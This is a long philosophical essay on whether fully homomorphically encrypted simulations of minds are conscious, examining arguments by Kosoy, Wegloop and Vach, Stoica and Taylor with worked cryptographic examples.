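A better defense is that no machine can give most keys short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, and each outputs at most one key. So on any machine, fewer than one in 1,024 of the 2^128 possible keys has a description shorter than 118 bits. If we choose the machine first and then pick the key at random, describing the key will almost always take about 128 bits. This removes much of the arbitrariness about the key, but it doesn't explain why computing time should count against a person's importance, or why each bit should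 halve that importance rather than reduce it by, say, one percent.

### Kosoy's test for a running program

Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, began as an attempt to work out how an AI agent should reason about a world that contains it. She told Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the usual models sharply separate the agent from its surroundings. Physics describes fields and particles, not what a camera will see, so an agent built this way has to add complicated rules for translating one into the other. It may also take silly ideas seriously. If someone throws a towel over its camera, it might suppose that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels go black, because that hypothesis is simple in terms of pixels, even though it is extremely complicated in terms of physics.

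Kosoy's agent instead starts with a description of the whole universe and looks for places where its own source code is running. It expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there. The agent is "infra-Bayesian" because it represents its uncertainty as a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best expected result under the worst of them. To search for itself, it needs a definition of a running program.

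In her comments on Aaronson's 2022 post, Kosoy gave the definition in words. The universe is running a program if and only if physical history would be different if the program's output were different. This counterfactual is about a different answer to a mathematical question, rather than a different machine state or input, as in Chalmers's counterfactuals. For example, someone who hasn't worked out 7 × 9 can ask what would follow if it equaled 42, even though it can't. If a calculator is displaying the product, its screen would be different, so the universe is running that computation, which it wouldn't be if nothing anywhere depended on the product.

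The formal version uses an operation called the bridge transform. It starts from the agent's joint beliefs about what programs output and what happens physically, and pairs each physical history with the set of outputs that fit it. For example, suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on. If the agent believes that the lamp lights only when the output is 1, only 1 fits the history, and the program is running. If the agent believes that the lamp would be on whatever the output, both outputs fit, and the lamp is no evidence that the program is running.

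This test excludes rocks and waterfalls without measuring the length of a mapping. If a chess program recommended a different move, the water would fall just as before.

### Why Alice should expect nothing

Kosoy applied the test to Gottesman's Alice, who enters the encryption to read secret emails. Her argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Alice experiences reading the emails if and only if the universe is running the program "Alice" with the emails as input.
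2. That requires the physical history to depend on what the program outputs, according to Alice's own model of physics and mathematics.
3. Alice can't predict how her possible outputs would affect the ciphertexts in the computer, which look more or less random to her.
4. So her model contains no link between the program and the physical history, and she should expect no experiences inside.

Suppose the computer's memory contains 712. This decrypts to 1 with the key 101, but to 0 with the key 89, because 712 is 8 × 89. If Alice can't tell which key is right, the number is consistent with both outputs. Here she could easily use the public key to rule out 89. With keys of realistic size, the public data would still determine the answer, but Alice would lack the computing power to find it. Kosoy allowed that the verdict might change if Alice knew the key or could find it by brute force inside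 her own mind.

The proposal that uses description length alone allows a search of 2^128 steps without penalty, because the program that does it is short, but Kosoy's proposal excludes it because no realistic agent could carry it out.

She also suspected that people who fall into black holes, real or simulated, have no experiences there. She guessed that the right physical history in the AdS/CFT setting is the one on the boundary, from which it is too hard to work out what happens inside the black hole. She said a precise analysis would need a formal treatment of AdS/CFT, which she wasn't ready to give.

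### From a sketch to a proof

Kosoy and Alexander Appel had published the theory's definitions in 2021, with proofs about how the bridge transform behaves. None of those proofs concerns encryption. Kosoy wrote that it "should be possible to show rigorously" that Alice has no experiences, and called her argument an informal sketch.

Turning it into a proof looks difficult. Semantic security concerns what efficient tests can tell apart, whereas the bridge transform depends on whether the same history fits both outputs. Under a fixed key, the set of ciphertexts that decrypt to 0 doesn't overlap with the set that decrypt to 1. An agent that knew all of mathematics would see that each ciphertext fits only one output, and would conclude that the program is running. Kosoy's verdict therefore also requires showing that an agent with limited computing power ends up with beliefs in which the two sets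 overlap. This requires a theory of how such agents learn, and there wasn't one. In 2025, Marcus Ogren described the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

Ogren made that remark in a post that revised the bridge transform using Kosoy's mathematics. The original version had an awkward property called monotonicity, which meant that whatever beliefs an agent started with, the result always left open the possibility that every program was running. So in 2022 the theory allowed for the possibility that encrypted Alice wasn't running, but nobody could use it to firmly conclude that she wasn't.

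The revised version, called the conservative bridge transform, starts from the results that leave the most outputs open, so it doesn't count a program as running without a reason in the agent's beliefs. An agent using it can conclude that a particular program is not running. Ogren proved that applying the transform to a finished set of beliefs about which programs are running leaves those beliefs unchanged, and that it can produce every consistent set of such beliefs. He didn't discuss encryption. The revision allows Kosoy's verdict to be stated within the theory, but the verdict still rests on her sketch.

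The revision also has a side effect. Ogren considered an agent with no beliefs about how programs and physical events are related. The original transform leaves every possibility open for this agent, while the conservative one gives the confident conclusion that the two are unconnected. If the agent then learns what the program outputs, the conclusion changes and the program counts as running. Learning something should ordinarily only rule possibilities out, but here it adds one the agent had excluded.

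### Does a mind depend on what someone knows?

That example is a small version of the main objection to Kosoy's answer. Suppose a company runs an encrypted brain for a customer who has the key. Only the customer can connect the ciphertexts to the brain program, so the program counts as running when the customer applies Kosoy's test but not when the company does. If the brain is in pain, the customer has a reason to stop the machine and the company has none, although they agree about every number in its memory.

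Alice's own case is also circular. The computer could show her the decryption key inside the encryption. If knowing the key is enough for her to have experiences, she would start having them when she read it, but on Kosoy's account nobody is there to read it.

A defender could reply that the theory describes what an agent should expect and care about, not which minds exist. People with different information often assign different probabilities to the same event, and nobody thinks this makes the event unreal. But this comparison works against Kosoy's conclusion. If the customer gives the company the key, the company will decide that someone was in the machine all along. The natural description is that the company had been wrong before, through no fault of its own. In that case, there was already a fact about the machine that the company didn't know, and Kosoy's argument can show at most what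 Alice should expect, not what will happen to her.

Defenders of weights have an easier reply, because their definition doesn't mention an agent. The shortest program that picks out a mind is equally short whether or not anyone knows it, and losing a key doesn't make the key longer. But they have difficulty justifying the penalty for running time, and without that penalty the encryption makes little difference.

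Kosoy's defenders could try to avoid depending on any particular person by asking what an efficient agent could work out in principle. Jessica Taylor's 2025 argument, in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, also appeals to efficiency. But Kosoy's defenders would still have to say what information the agent starts with, because anyone who has the key can decrypt the whole run efficiently.

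## One run, two decryptions: the argument from ambiguity, 2023 and 2024

Drucker's puzzle is whether an encrypted run contains a mind. A ciphertext can sometimes decrypt to different messages with different keys. If this could happen to a whole simulation, a single run would decrypt to one person's afternoon with the first key and to a different afternoon with the second. In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach use this possibility to argue that no computer program can reproduce a particular person's experiences. Their paper is undated but cites work from 2017, so it was written no earlier than that.

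### Same behavior, same experience

Imagine a person in a room with a screen, speakers, a camera and a microphone. A file, A, contains everything the screen and speakers play. The camera and microphone record the person's response in another file, A*. Suppose a computer program, P, also turns A into A*, and matches the person's responses to every other input equally well.

Wegloop and Vach start from the premise that if a program responds to every input as the person would, running it produces the same experience the person would have. Their second premise is that the experience depends only on the program and its input, not on how somebody prepared that input.

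Let A be a video of someone asking "What is your name?" and C a video of a cat playing with yarn. Watching A would be a very different experience from watching C. Let E(P) be the program that performs P's computation on ciphertexts, and which is the same for every key. Suppose that a single ciphertext, B, decrypts to A with one key and to C with another.

1. Encrypt A with the first key, which gives B. Run E(P) on B and decrypt the result with the first key. The whole procedure turns A into A*, just as the person would. By the behavior premise, it produces the experience of being asked one's name.
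2. Encrypt C with the second key, which also gives B. Run E(P) on B and decrypt the result with the second key. By the same premise, this produces the experience of watching a cat.
3. By the input premise, the experience comes from running E(P) on B. But that run is identical in both cases, so the two experiences would have to be the same, and they aren't.

Wegloop and Vach conclude that the behavior premise is false. They also consider rejecting the input premise, in which case a B made from the question might produce a different experience from an identical B made from the cat video or generated at random. They argue that nobody would then know which B to use to produce a given experience. This is less convincing, because someone who wanted the experience of the question could encrypt the question. But few functionalists would want to say that identical runs differ in experience because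 of how somebody prepared the input, so functionalists need another answer to the argument.

### The example with keys 3 and 5

To show that a ciphertext like B is possible, Wegloop and Vach use the whole-number scheme without any noise, so a bit x becomes x + pq and dividing by the key p leaves x. These four numbers cover every combination of two bits:

| Number | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
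|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The list 15, 6, 10, 16, 16, 15, 10, 6, 10 therefore decrypts to 001110101 with key 3 and to 010110010 with key 5. (The paper mentions keys 5 and 7 in places, but the calculations use 3 and 5.)

Wegloop and Vach then run a small circuit on this list. They compute x AND y as xy, NOT x as 1 − x, and x OR y as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). For example, 15 OR 6 is 1 − (−14)(−5) = −69, and NOT −69 is 70. The circuit outputs the AND of its three parts.

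| Part of the circuit | Result on the ciphertexts | With key 3 | With key 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT (bit 1 OR bit 2) | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| (bit 3 AND bit 4) OR (bit 5 AND bit 6) | −38,000 | 1 | 0 |
| (bit 7 AND NOT bit 8) OR bit 9 | 460 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | −1,223,600,000 | 1 | 0 |

Both columns are correct. The circuit outputs 1 for the first message and 0 for the second, so one series of multiplications and subtractions has correctly answered two different questions. Wegloop and Vach prove that any two different primes, however large, can serve as the keys.

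### Two computations in one machine

The example works because of the Chinese remainder theorem. For two keys with no common factor, such as 3 and 5, every pair of remainders occurs exactly once among any 15 consecutive whole numbers. A number's remainders modulo 3 and 5 therefore determine its remainder modulo 15, and vice versa. Each number in the list holds two separate bits, one for each key. Replacing 15 with 10 changes only the bit for key 3, and replacing it with 6 changes only the bit for key 5. Adding or multiplying two of these numbers acts on both bits at once, without either bit affecting the other.

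So it is natural to say that the machine runs two computations at the same time. Many FHE schemes deliberately pack hundreds or thousands of values into each ciphertext so that a single operation works on all of them, though one key normally decrypts them all. Wegloop and Vach themselves point out that their method could handle two video calls with as many runs of E(P) as P would need for one call.

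However, adding the second computation requires numbers with more possible values. A number needs at least four to hold two independent bits, and at least 1,024 to hold ten. Someone also has to choose the second message. B contains the cat only because whoever chose the values of q put it there. If someone encrypts the first message with key 3 and chooses every q at random, each number has about a one in five chance of leaving the right remainder for the second message when divided by 5. The chance that all nine numbers do is about one in two million, and for a video the chance would be negligible.

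If the machine runs two simulations, a functionalist can say that it produces two experiences. Decrypting with the first key shows one simulated person's answer, and decrypting with the second shows the other's. The contradiction in step 3 depends on the assumption that a run has only one experience. Wegloop and Vach's definitions allow a run to have several experiences in parallel, but their behavior premise requires the total experience to be indistinguishable from what the one person in the room would experience. If the premise instead required the run to produce at least that person's experience, no contradiction would follow.

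The behavior premise is also much stronger than computational functionalism. It implies that experience depends only on inputs and outputs, so Aaronson's giant lookup table would have the same experiences as the person whose answers it contains. Functionalists who think the steps in between matter do not accept this premise.

### Can a secure scheme have two readings?

As Wegloop and Vach say, their scheme isn't secure. Anyone who sees the list can recover both keys, 3 and 5, by computing the greatest common divisor of 15 and 6 and that of 15 and 10. In this case, at least, someone who studies the machine can find the second life.

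In a secure scheme with published keys, by contrast, the public data normally allow only one secret key. Other numbers still turn ciphertexts into bits, but those bits soon become inconsistent with the computation. In the earlier example, the secret key is 101, 508 is a ciphertext for 1, and 305 is a ciphertext for 0. With the wrong key, 89, both decrypt to 0. Their product is 154,940, which is 9 less than a multiple of 89. Since 9 is odd, the product decrypts to 1, although 0 AND 0 should be 0. With the right key, the product decrypts to 0, the correct result for 1 AND 0.

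A wrong key could in principle fit a long run by luck, but this is extremely unlikely. As a rough estimate, suppose each multiplication has an even chance of coming out right under a wrong key. After 1,000 multiplications, the chance that any wrong key among the 2^128 possible keys still fits is below 1 in 10^262. A brain simulation would need vastly more than 1,000 multiplications.

Two meaningful readings are possible if someone designs the public data to allow them. Suppose the keys are 101 and 103. The number 10,304 is 2 more than a multiple of 101 and 4 more than a multiple of 103, so it is a noisy ciphertext for 0 with either key. A public key made entirely of such numbers would fit both keys. The number 5,255 is 3 more than a multiple of 101 and 2 more than a multiple of 103, so it decrypts to 1 with 101 and to 0 with 103. For 5,254, the differences are 2 and 1, so it decrypts to 0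 with 101 and to 1 with 103. The sum, 10,509, decrypts to 1 with both keys, which is right because 1 XOR 0 and 0 XOR 1 are both 1.

In 2013, Jung Hee Cheon, Jean-Sébastien Coron and colleagues built a full version of the whole-number scheme this way, with many secret primes and one bit for each. For bootstrapping, the encrypted copy of the key must also be ambiguous, decrypting with each prime to the data needed for that prime.

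An ordinary encrypted brain is therefore not ambiguous in Wegloop and Vach's sense. An encrypted brain can have two readings, but only if somebody has loaded two brains, or two sets of experiences for the same brain, into the ciphertexts. If the scheme is secure, people without the keys may not be able to tell whether the brain they have has one reading or two.

This makes it harder to know how many minds there are and creates a new way to do harm by accident. Someone could buy a machine that simulates a happy person, check on that person regularly with the key, and never discover that a second person is suffering in the same ciphertexts. Wegloop and Vach instead use their argument to suggest that simulating a person who appears to suffer might be ethically equivalent to simulating one who appears happy, though they advise people to act as if the apparent suffering might be real.

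### Every experience a run could simulate

Wegloop and Vach discuss several ways to avoid their conclusion. One is to deny that logic applies to consciousness, so that one run can both have and lack an experience. They reply that nobody would then know how to produce a given experience, and peeling an orange would be as reasonable an attempt as running a program. Another is to hold that every physical process produces every possible experience, a view they call hyper-panpsychism. A simulation would then produce the desired experience, but so would every other physical process.

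The most important way they consider to avoid the contradiction is the principle that a computation produces every experience that someone could interpret it as simulating. This is close to the answer that the machine runs two computations. They agree that the principle removes the contradiction, but they reject it because they think it leads back to hyper-panpsychism.

Wegloop and Vach argue for this with a box of sand. Someone picks out n yes-or-no facts about the grains that match the bits of the input A. Then the box shakes, and the facts change at random. Any particular selection of facts would take a very long time to match the output A*. But with twice as many facts to choose from, there are so many possible selections that one will probably match almost at once. For 10 bits and 20 facts, there are 184,756 selections. By their formula, the chance of a match passes 50 percent in less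 than one percent of the time that a single fact takes to change. For longer files, the time shrinks toward zero. They conclude that under this principle the sand would simulate people too.

The sand example repeats Putnam's argument about the rock and has the same flaw. The person choosing the grains must already know A* and picks whichever grains end up matching it. If the input had been the cat video, the same grains would not have given the right response. The keys 3 and 5 are fixed before the run and work for every input. A functionalist can accept that a run produces every experience it simulates under such a mapping. On that view, the run with two keys produces two experiences and the sand produces none.

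Wegloop and Vach allow that simulations might have some experiences, just not those of the simulated person. They think that physically copying a person, rather than simulating them, might copy their experiences. Their conclusion would follow if running a computation were too ambiguous to determine an experience, but their example shows only that one machine can run two programs.

### Eight readings of one gate

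*Grounded Computation & Consciousness (2024)* uses the term "interpretational ambiguity" for the general problem that several computations can describe the same physical system. Wegloop and Vach had to construct a special ciphertext to get two readings, but Stoica (2023) argues in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* that every computer already has an enormous number of readings, so no computer has definite thoughts, even about a number.

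His simplest example is a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer. The knob can be at a or b, and the switch at c or d. The pointer goes to y if the knob is at b and the switch is at c, and otherwise it goes to x. An engineer who wants to use the device as a logic gate has to decide which positions mean 1 and which mean 0. There are eight ways to do this. In the table, p is the value of the knob and q the value of the switch.

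| Knob at b | Switch at c | Pointer at y | The device computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | p AND q |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | NOT (p AND q) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | p AND (NOT q) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (NOT p) OR q |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (NOT p) AND q |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | p OR (NOT q) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | NOT (p OR q) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | p OR q |

Stoica is right that nothing in the device favors one row. But a functionalist can reply that all eight rows describe the same pattern, in which one combination of inputs gives one output and the remaining three give the opposite output. The other eight of the 16 possible two-input gates don't fit the device under any labeling. XOR, for example, doesn't fit because it gives each output for two combinations. If consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects, as Chalmers holds, then swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout a brain simulation changes the description but not the mind.

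Stoica regards encryption as a more elaborate kind of relabeling, and he uses FHE to show that a computer can also work on encrypted data. He takes this as evidence for "substructure independence", the principle that a machine's states need not have the same internal structure as the data they represent.

### All the answers at once

Stoica then proves a theorem about programs that keep their input in memory on a machine with a clock that never repeats a reading. On such a machine, two different inputs lead to two series of states that never meet. For example, when a program that squares numbers is given the input 2, the machine goes from a state that contains 2 and no result to a state that contains 2 and 4. With the input 3, it ends up with 3 and 9. We can relabel the machine by reading every state in the first series as the matching state in the second, and vice versa. All the transitions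 are still correct, including those that would have happened with the other input. Stoica concludes that a machine that has squared 2 has also squared 3.

The same method works for any two inputs of any program of this kind. For n-bit inputs, at least (2ⁿ − 2)! relabelings swap a given pair, which is 720 for three bits. These relabelings pass Chalmers's counterfactual test, so excluding them would require another criterion.

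Stoica demonstrated this with a program for dividing a set of numbers into two groups with equal totals. In his introductory example, two friends want to share three 5¢ coins, two 10¢ coins and a 25¢ coin equally. There are 64 ways to hand out the coins. The program checks only the worst one, in which one friend gets everything and is 60¢ ahead. Stoica then decodes this result into the result for any other division. For example, if the other friend gets the 25¢ coin and a 5¢ coin, the decoding subtracts twice their value: 60 − 2 × 30 = 0. This division is fair, and Stoica says the program had already checked it in encrypted form.

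But the decoding itself does the calculation, since anyone who knows the coins and the proposed division can work out that it is fair without running the program. Stoica anticipates this objection and grants that his decoding is equivalent to undoing the original calculation and doing the new one. He argues that it is still a genuine reinterpretation because it goes directly from one result to the other. He also says that reading out all the results takes time proportional to 2ⁿ, so his program doesn't provide a fast way to solve hard problems. In this respect it is like Aaronson's waterfall, where whoever translates the final state does the computation.

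Stoica extends the example to a server that runs an AI. Customers encrypt their requests with personal keys, and by chance many different requests look identical once encrypted. The server checks the encrypted request once, and every customer decodes a correct answer to a different question. The AI also remarks on the number it found, saying for example that seven reminds it of Snow White. With the right decoding, other customers receive remarks about other numbers, and someone who uses the wrong key gets a different history of the AI's thoughts. Stoica also describes a key that would make an AI trained on the history of our world appear to have learned the history of the Star Wars universe.

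The formula for these keys produces the other thoughts by running the server's whole computation backward to the start, changing the input, and running it forward again. A customer who decodes a remark about Snow White from a remark about D'Artagnan has therefore rerun the AI. Decrypting a result in FHE doesn't involve rerunning the program. Decrypting the output of Wegloop and Vach's circuit takes just one division for each key. Both of the circuit's computations take place in the machine, whereas Stoica's extra computations take place in the decoding.

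### Which readings a functionalist can reject

Chalmers's condition that each component must have its own physical region also distinguishes the two cases. In the whole-number scheme, each simulated neuron has its own ciphertexts, and the key decrypts them without using anything else in memory. With Stoica's relabelings of the AI, what one memory cell stands for can depend on the contents of all the others. So the encrypted brain meets the condition and the Star Wars reading doesn't. (Schemes that pack many neurons into one ciphertext fit it less neatly.)

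Stoica argues that this condition would make ordinary computing impossible. A universal computer can simulate machines built differently from itself, and he thinks it couldn't do so if its states had to share their structure. But he seems to confuse two kinds of structure. A phone emulating an old game console has a different processor and much more memory, yet it keeps a separate record of each of the console's memory cells, which is all Chalmers needs.

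Stoica also replies that we can call anything a part. Given any relabeling, we can trace each simulated component back to some pattern in the machine, however scattered, and declare that pattern to be the component, so every relabeling would meet the condition. Chalmers avoids this by requiring separate regions, but a functionalist still has to explain why regions matter and patterns spread across the whole memory don't. That is part of explaining what belongs to the machine itself.

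A commenter on the forum post *The cacophony hypothesis* suggested that a simulation is valid if suitable mathematical proofs about it exist, such as a proof that the simulated person's favorite ice cream is vanilla. An encrypted simulation passes this test because the proofs exist even if nobody without the key could write them. A run that two keys decrypt to two different people would have proofs about both.

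A machine can still implement several computations, as Chalmers accepted in a passage Stoica quotes. A functionalist only has to deny that the number is unlimited or that the readings contradict one another. If one machine implements two people who disagree about ice cream, the machine doesn't have contradictory thoughts, any more than a room with two such people in it does.

### Do human minds have the same ambiguity?

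Stoica's theorem applies to brains as well as computers, because brains keep records of the past and don't return to earlier states. He argues that if the mind were a computation, each brain would support an immense number of minds with every possible set of beliefs. So he needs a reason to think that human minds are not like this. The first version of *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, from June 2023, used an "indexical argument" for this step, while later versions, including the one from December 2023, use probability.

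Stoica argues that if minds were computations, your brain would support many of them. Among those that remember reading Stoica's paper, a few have a reasonably consistent picture of the world. Far more have beliefs that don't fit together, such as living on the tenth floor of a one-story house, and more still are close to random noise. If all these minds existed and you were equally likely to be any of them, you would almost certainly be one of the confused ones. But your beliefs are fairly consistent, so Stoica concludes that your mind isn't a computation.

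He also puts this in terms of Bayes' theorem. Let H be the hypothesis that the mind is a computation, and C the observation that your beliefs are consistent. He assumes that C is certain if H is false, so that

P(H | C) = P(C | H) P(H) / [P(C | H) P(H) + 1 − P(H)].

If P(H) starts at one half and P(C | H) is one in a million, the probability of H falls to about one in a million. Stoica thinks P(C | H) is actually far smaller.

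Each person can make this observation only about their own mind, since the people we meet would seem consistent in any case. Even then, the observation could be wrong, because a confused mind might falsely remember having checked its beliefs and found them consistent. Stoica also accepts that a consistent simulation of a person, which he calls a "computational zombie", could reason the same way and wrongly conclude that it wasn't a computation.

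The larger difficulty is that P(C | H) is tiny only if H includes the claim that every relabeling of a brain is a mind, which functionalists who follow Chalmers deny. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 50 percent that the mind isn't a computation, 25 percent that it is one and every relabeling counts, and 25 percent that it is one and only restricted mappings count. If restricted mappings leave a brain with a single, consistent mind, then finding one's beliefs consistent practically rules out the version in which every relabeling counts. The probability that the mind isn't a computation rises to about 67 percent and the probability of functionalism with restricted mappings rises to about 33 percent, so the odds between them are still 2 to 1.

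## Does an encrypted mind know more than physics determines? Taylor's argument of 2025

An ordinary encrypted run has only one reading that fits the whole computation, and the data in the machine normally determine that reading. A functionalist can therefore say that the run contains a definite mind, even if nobody could ever find it. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted this in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (October 2025). She argued that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if no key exists anywhere in the universe, and that strict physicalism, the view that physics is the whole of reality, is then probably false.

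### Physics, mind and reality

Taylor describes the world with three sets. P contains the possible physical states of the universe, as a finished physics would describe them. M contains the possible mental states, each of which lists all the minds and what they believe. R contains the possible states of reality as a whole, which might include more than physics can detect. For example, if our universe is a computer simulation, reality includes the computer that runs it.

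Three maps connect these sets:

- f: R → P gives the physical state that goes with each state of reality.
- g: R → M gives the mental state that goes with each state of reality.
- h: P → M gives the mental state that goes with each physical state.

The map h exists only if two states of reality with the same physics always contain the same minds. Philosophers call this supervenience. If it holds, h(f(r)) = g(r) for every r, so going from reality to mind by way of physics gives the same result as going directly.

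Taylor assumes natural supervenience, which she takes from Chalmers. Her earlier post *generalizing zombie arguments* explains it as the claim that mental facts never differ between two "realistic" worlds with the same physical facts, though it isn't entirely clear which worlds count as realistic. The claim is fairly weak, since it would hold even if a separate law of nature connected minds to matter, and it sets no limit on how long calculating h would take.

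Her argument then has ten premises.

| Step | Premise | What someone who rejects it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A finished physics would describe every possible physical state of the universe. | Even an ideal physics would fail. |
| 2 | Minds exist and have beliefs. | Nobody really believes anything. |
| 3 | Physics and mind are aspects of one reality. | They have no common basis. |
| 4 | The physical state fixes the mental state. | Something outside physics, such as a soul, makes a difference. |
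| 5 | A digital computer running a program can be conscious. | Brains do something no computer can, or only certain materials can support a mind. |
| 6 | FHE can resist every efficient attack that physics allows. | Every scheme has an efficient attack. |
| 7 | A conscious program stays conscious under encryption if the key is nearby. | Adding a layer of software can remove a mind. |
| 8 | Moving the key farther away changes nothing. | A mind ends or fades as a separate object moves away. |
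| 9 | Destroying a distant key changes nothing. | A mind depends on faraway events that make no difference to its hardware. |
| 10 | The encrypted mind knows things that nobody could efficiently work out from the present physical state. | The distant past matters directly, or the mind doesn't really know anything. |

Most functionalists would accept the first five steps. Step 5 is the obvious one for everyone else to reject. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) rejects it for reasons close to Searle's, arguing that computation is a description that needs an experiencing agent to divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. Taylor supports the step with Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons. She also points out that anyone who knew that computers can't be conscious would know that we don't live in a computer simulation, which seems a lot to learn from the philosophy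 of mind. This second argument works only against people who claim to know that computers can't be conscious, not against those who merely find it likely.

Nobody has proved step 6 either. A proof that FHE is secure would show that P and NP are different, which remains an open question. Taylor's argument also requires that quantum computers can't break the encryption, and that no physical process with more computing power could break it.

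### With the key beside the computer

Step 7 starts with the easiest case, in which the key is at hand. Taylor compares the encryption to a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer so that other programs can run inside it. Few functionalists think a simulated person would lose consciousness if someone moved the simulation into a virtual machine. Since encryption hides nothing in practice when the key is at hand, she sees no reason to treat it differently.

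The intuition behind this is that you "can't get something from nothing". Taylor imagines a company that uses brain emulations as workers and encrypts them while they work, hoping to get the results without anyone having to experience the work. It then decrypts their output, which might include papers about consciousness. The company has only added encryption. It hasn't found a way to remove the part of the brain responsible for experience while preserving the behavior, and Taylor doubts that encryption alone would prevent the experience.

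The intuition alone would also support attributing experiences to Aaronson's giant lookup table, which would produce a worker's results but which many functionalists would say has no experiences. The encrypted worker has a better claim because the computer goes through all the intermediate steps. *Representation biases* (2025), a paper on what researchers can learn from the representations inside neural networks, notes that each step of a homomorphic computation produces an encrypted representation that decrypts to the one at the same step of the original. So the company could decrypt every moment of the working day, not just the finished papers.

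Taylor calls people who accept digital minds but reject encrypted ones "picky quasi-functionalists". They can point to a physical difference between the two. A virtual machine usually follows one branch of a program at a time, whereas an encrypted machine computes both branches and cancels one. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on which physical events cause which others could say that this difference matters. Kanai and Ma, for instance, require the relevant computation to be an intrinsic property of the physical system. On a view like theirs, the location of the key is irrelevant, so steps 8 and 9 are easy to accept and the argument depends almost entirely on step 7.

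### One centimeter at a time

Taylor next imagines moving the key away from the computer, one centimeter at a time, until it is a light-year away. This takes almost a billion billion moves, and she assumes that none of them affects the mind. She stops at a light-year so that someone could still, in principle, fetch the key.

Arguments made of many tiny steps can go wrong. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough of them does. Mogensen uses vagueness to resist Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one by one. However, the key isn't part of the computer in the way that neurons are part of the brain or grains are part of the heap, and the computer does exactly the same thing at every stage. Mogensen's answer also needs an assumption about the holistic structure of conscious neural activity, which he considers its greatest weakness.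 It is hard to see what the equivalent assumption about a key would be.

Taylor supports the step by imagining that the computer finishes its run while the key is far away, and that someone then brings the key back and decrypts the results. If distance had removed the consciousness, the company would again have the results of a conscious computation without the consciousness, this time only because it had stored the key, which is just a number, far away.

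Some people will prefer to say that the mind gradually fades as the key moves away. Weights based on how hard a mind is to locate have roughly this effect if they count the effort of searching. Taylor objects that the fading would make no difference to anyone's behavior. Defenders of weights never said it would, so her objection may not persuade them.

### After the key is gone

In step 9, someone destroys the distant key. The intuition about getting something from nothing helps less here, because without the key no readable results come back. Taylor relies mainly on locality, the idea that a mind can't depend directly on events a light-year away. If destroying the key immediately changed the mind's behavior, people could send signals faster than light. If it removed the experience without changing the behavior, the simulated person would go on describing experiences they no longer had, like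 a philosophical zombie.

The speed of light guarantees only that burning the key changes nothing at the computer for a year. After that, a little heat from the fire might reach the computer, and a stubborn opponent could say that the mind ends then. To rule this out, Taylor needs the stronger principle that a system's mental states depend only on its own physical state and not on distant objects. That principle is plausible, but anyone who accepts it can skip step 8, because it implies that the key never mattered, even when it was in the same room.

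She adds a case in which someone destroys the key and later recovers it by guessing or by trying every possibility. If the mind needed the key to be conscious, its consciousness would presumably stop when the key was destroyed and return when the key was recovered, with no change in the computer. Taylor finds it highly dubious that the search itself produces the experience, even though it is real computational work, because searching for a key is nothing like simulating a brain. The search would also take just as long if the encrypted data were a weather forecast.

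In a note at the end of her post, Taylor raises a problem she doesn't pursue. To stop rocks from counting as minds, some philosophers use causal conditions like those of Chalmers, while others, such as Jeff Buechner, allow only interpretations that are computationally realistic. The encrypted mind meets the causal conditions with or without a key. It also meets the realism requirement if "realistic" means only that decrypting is fast. But someone who excludes rocks by requiring that people could find the interpretation has a reason to reject step 9.

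### Determined but not computable in time

Step 10 follows from the way FHE works. The physical state of the computer determines what each ciphertext contains, but nobody knows an efficient way to work it out without the key. In Taylor's terms, h exists but isn't efficiently computable.

Taylor imagines an observer who knows the complete present state of the universe and can do any calculation that a quantum computer can do efficiently. This observer can't work out what the encrypted person is thinking, but the person knows. The person might also know the decryption key, or the answer to a problem so hard that nobody outside could solve it. Taylor sums this up as "mind exceeds physics, epistemically".

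The encryption doesn't make the computer better at solving hard problems, so somebody would have to supply the answer. The designer of a huge jigsaw puzzle, for example, knows how the pieces fit without having to solve it. The designer could encrypt the solution, have the computer show it to the simulated person, and destroy every other copy. The simulated person would then know how to complete a puzzle that perhaps nobody else could solve.

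For any one encrypted mind, there is a fast program that can read it, which is the ordinary decryption program with the right key written into it. But if the encryption is secure, no single fast program works for all keys. Taylor's h has to cover every possible physical state, so her claim that it is "not efficiently computable" stands. That claim is about the lack of a general method, and it doesn't imply that any particular machine lacks something its mind would need.

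One commenter asked about a run that decrypts to a second, barely conscious mind under another key. Taylor replied that almost all short keys would give only noise if there were no way to check them, and that she didn't know whether anyone could deliberately encrypt two minds at once. Schemes with several secret primes make this possible, but that isn't a problem for step 4, because a single member of M can list two minds.

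### Can the observer look up the key in the past?

Someone generated the key, so an observer who knew the whole history of the universe could look it up. Taylor saw this complication and answered that an experience can depend on the distant past only through what the past has left behind.

A commenter asked about reversibility, which makes the difficulty worse. The basic equations of quantum mechanics are reversible, so the present state of the universe determines its earlier states. An observer who had the complete present state could run it backward on a quantum computer to a time when the key existed. This should take roughly as many steps as the universe took to get from that time to the present, which is astronomically many but counts as efficient. If so, the state of the whole universe efficiently determines what the encrypted person is thinking, and step 10 is wrong as Taylor first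 states it.

Taylor replied that someone could erase the key very far away, after which its information would spread out as heat or fall into a black hole. That would stop any real investigator, but her observer is supposed to know the state of the entire universe, including the heat. Her second reply is better. If mental states depend only on the local physical state, the fair test is whether an observer can read the mind from the computer and its immediate surroundings. The traces of the key have left that region, so running the region backward wouldn't recover the key. Step 10 is therefore plausible for the computer but doubtful for the universe as a whole.

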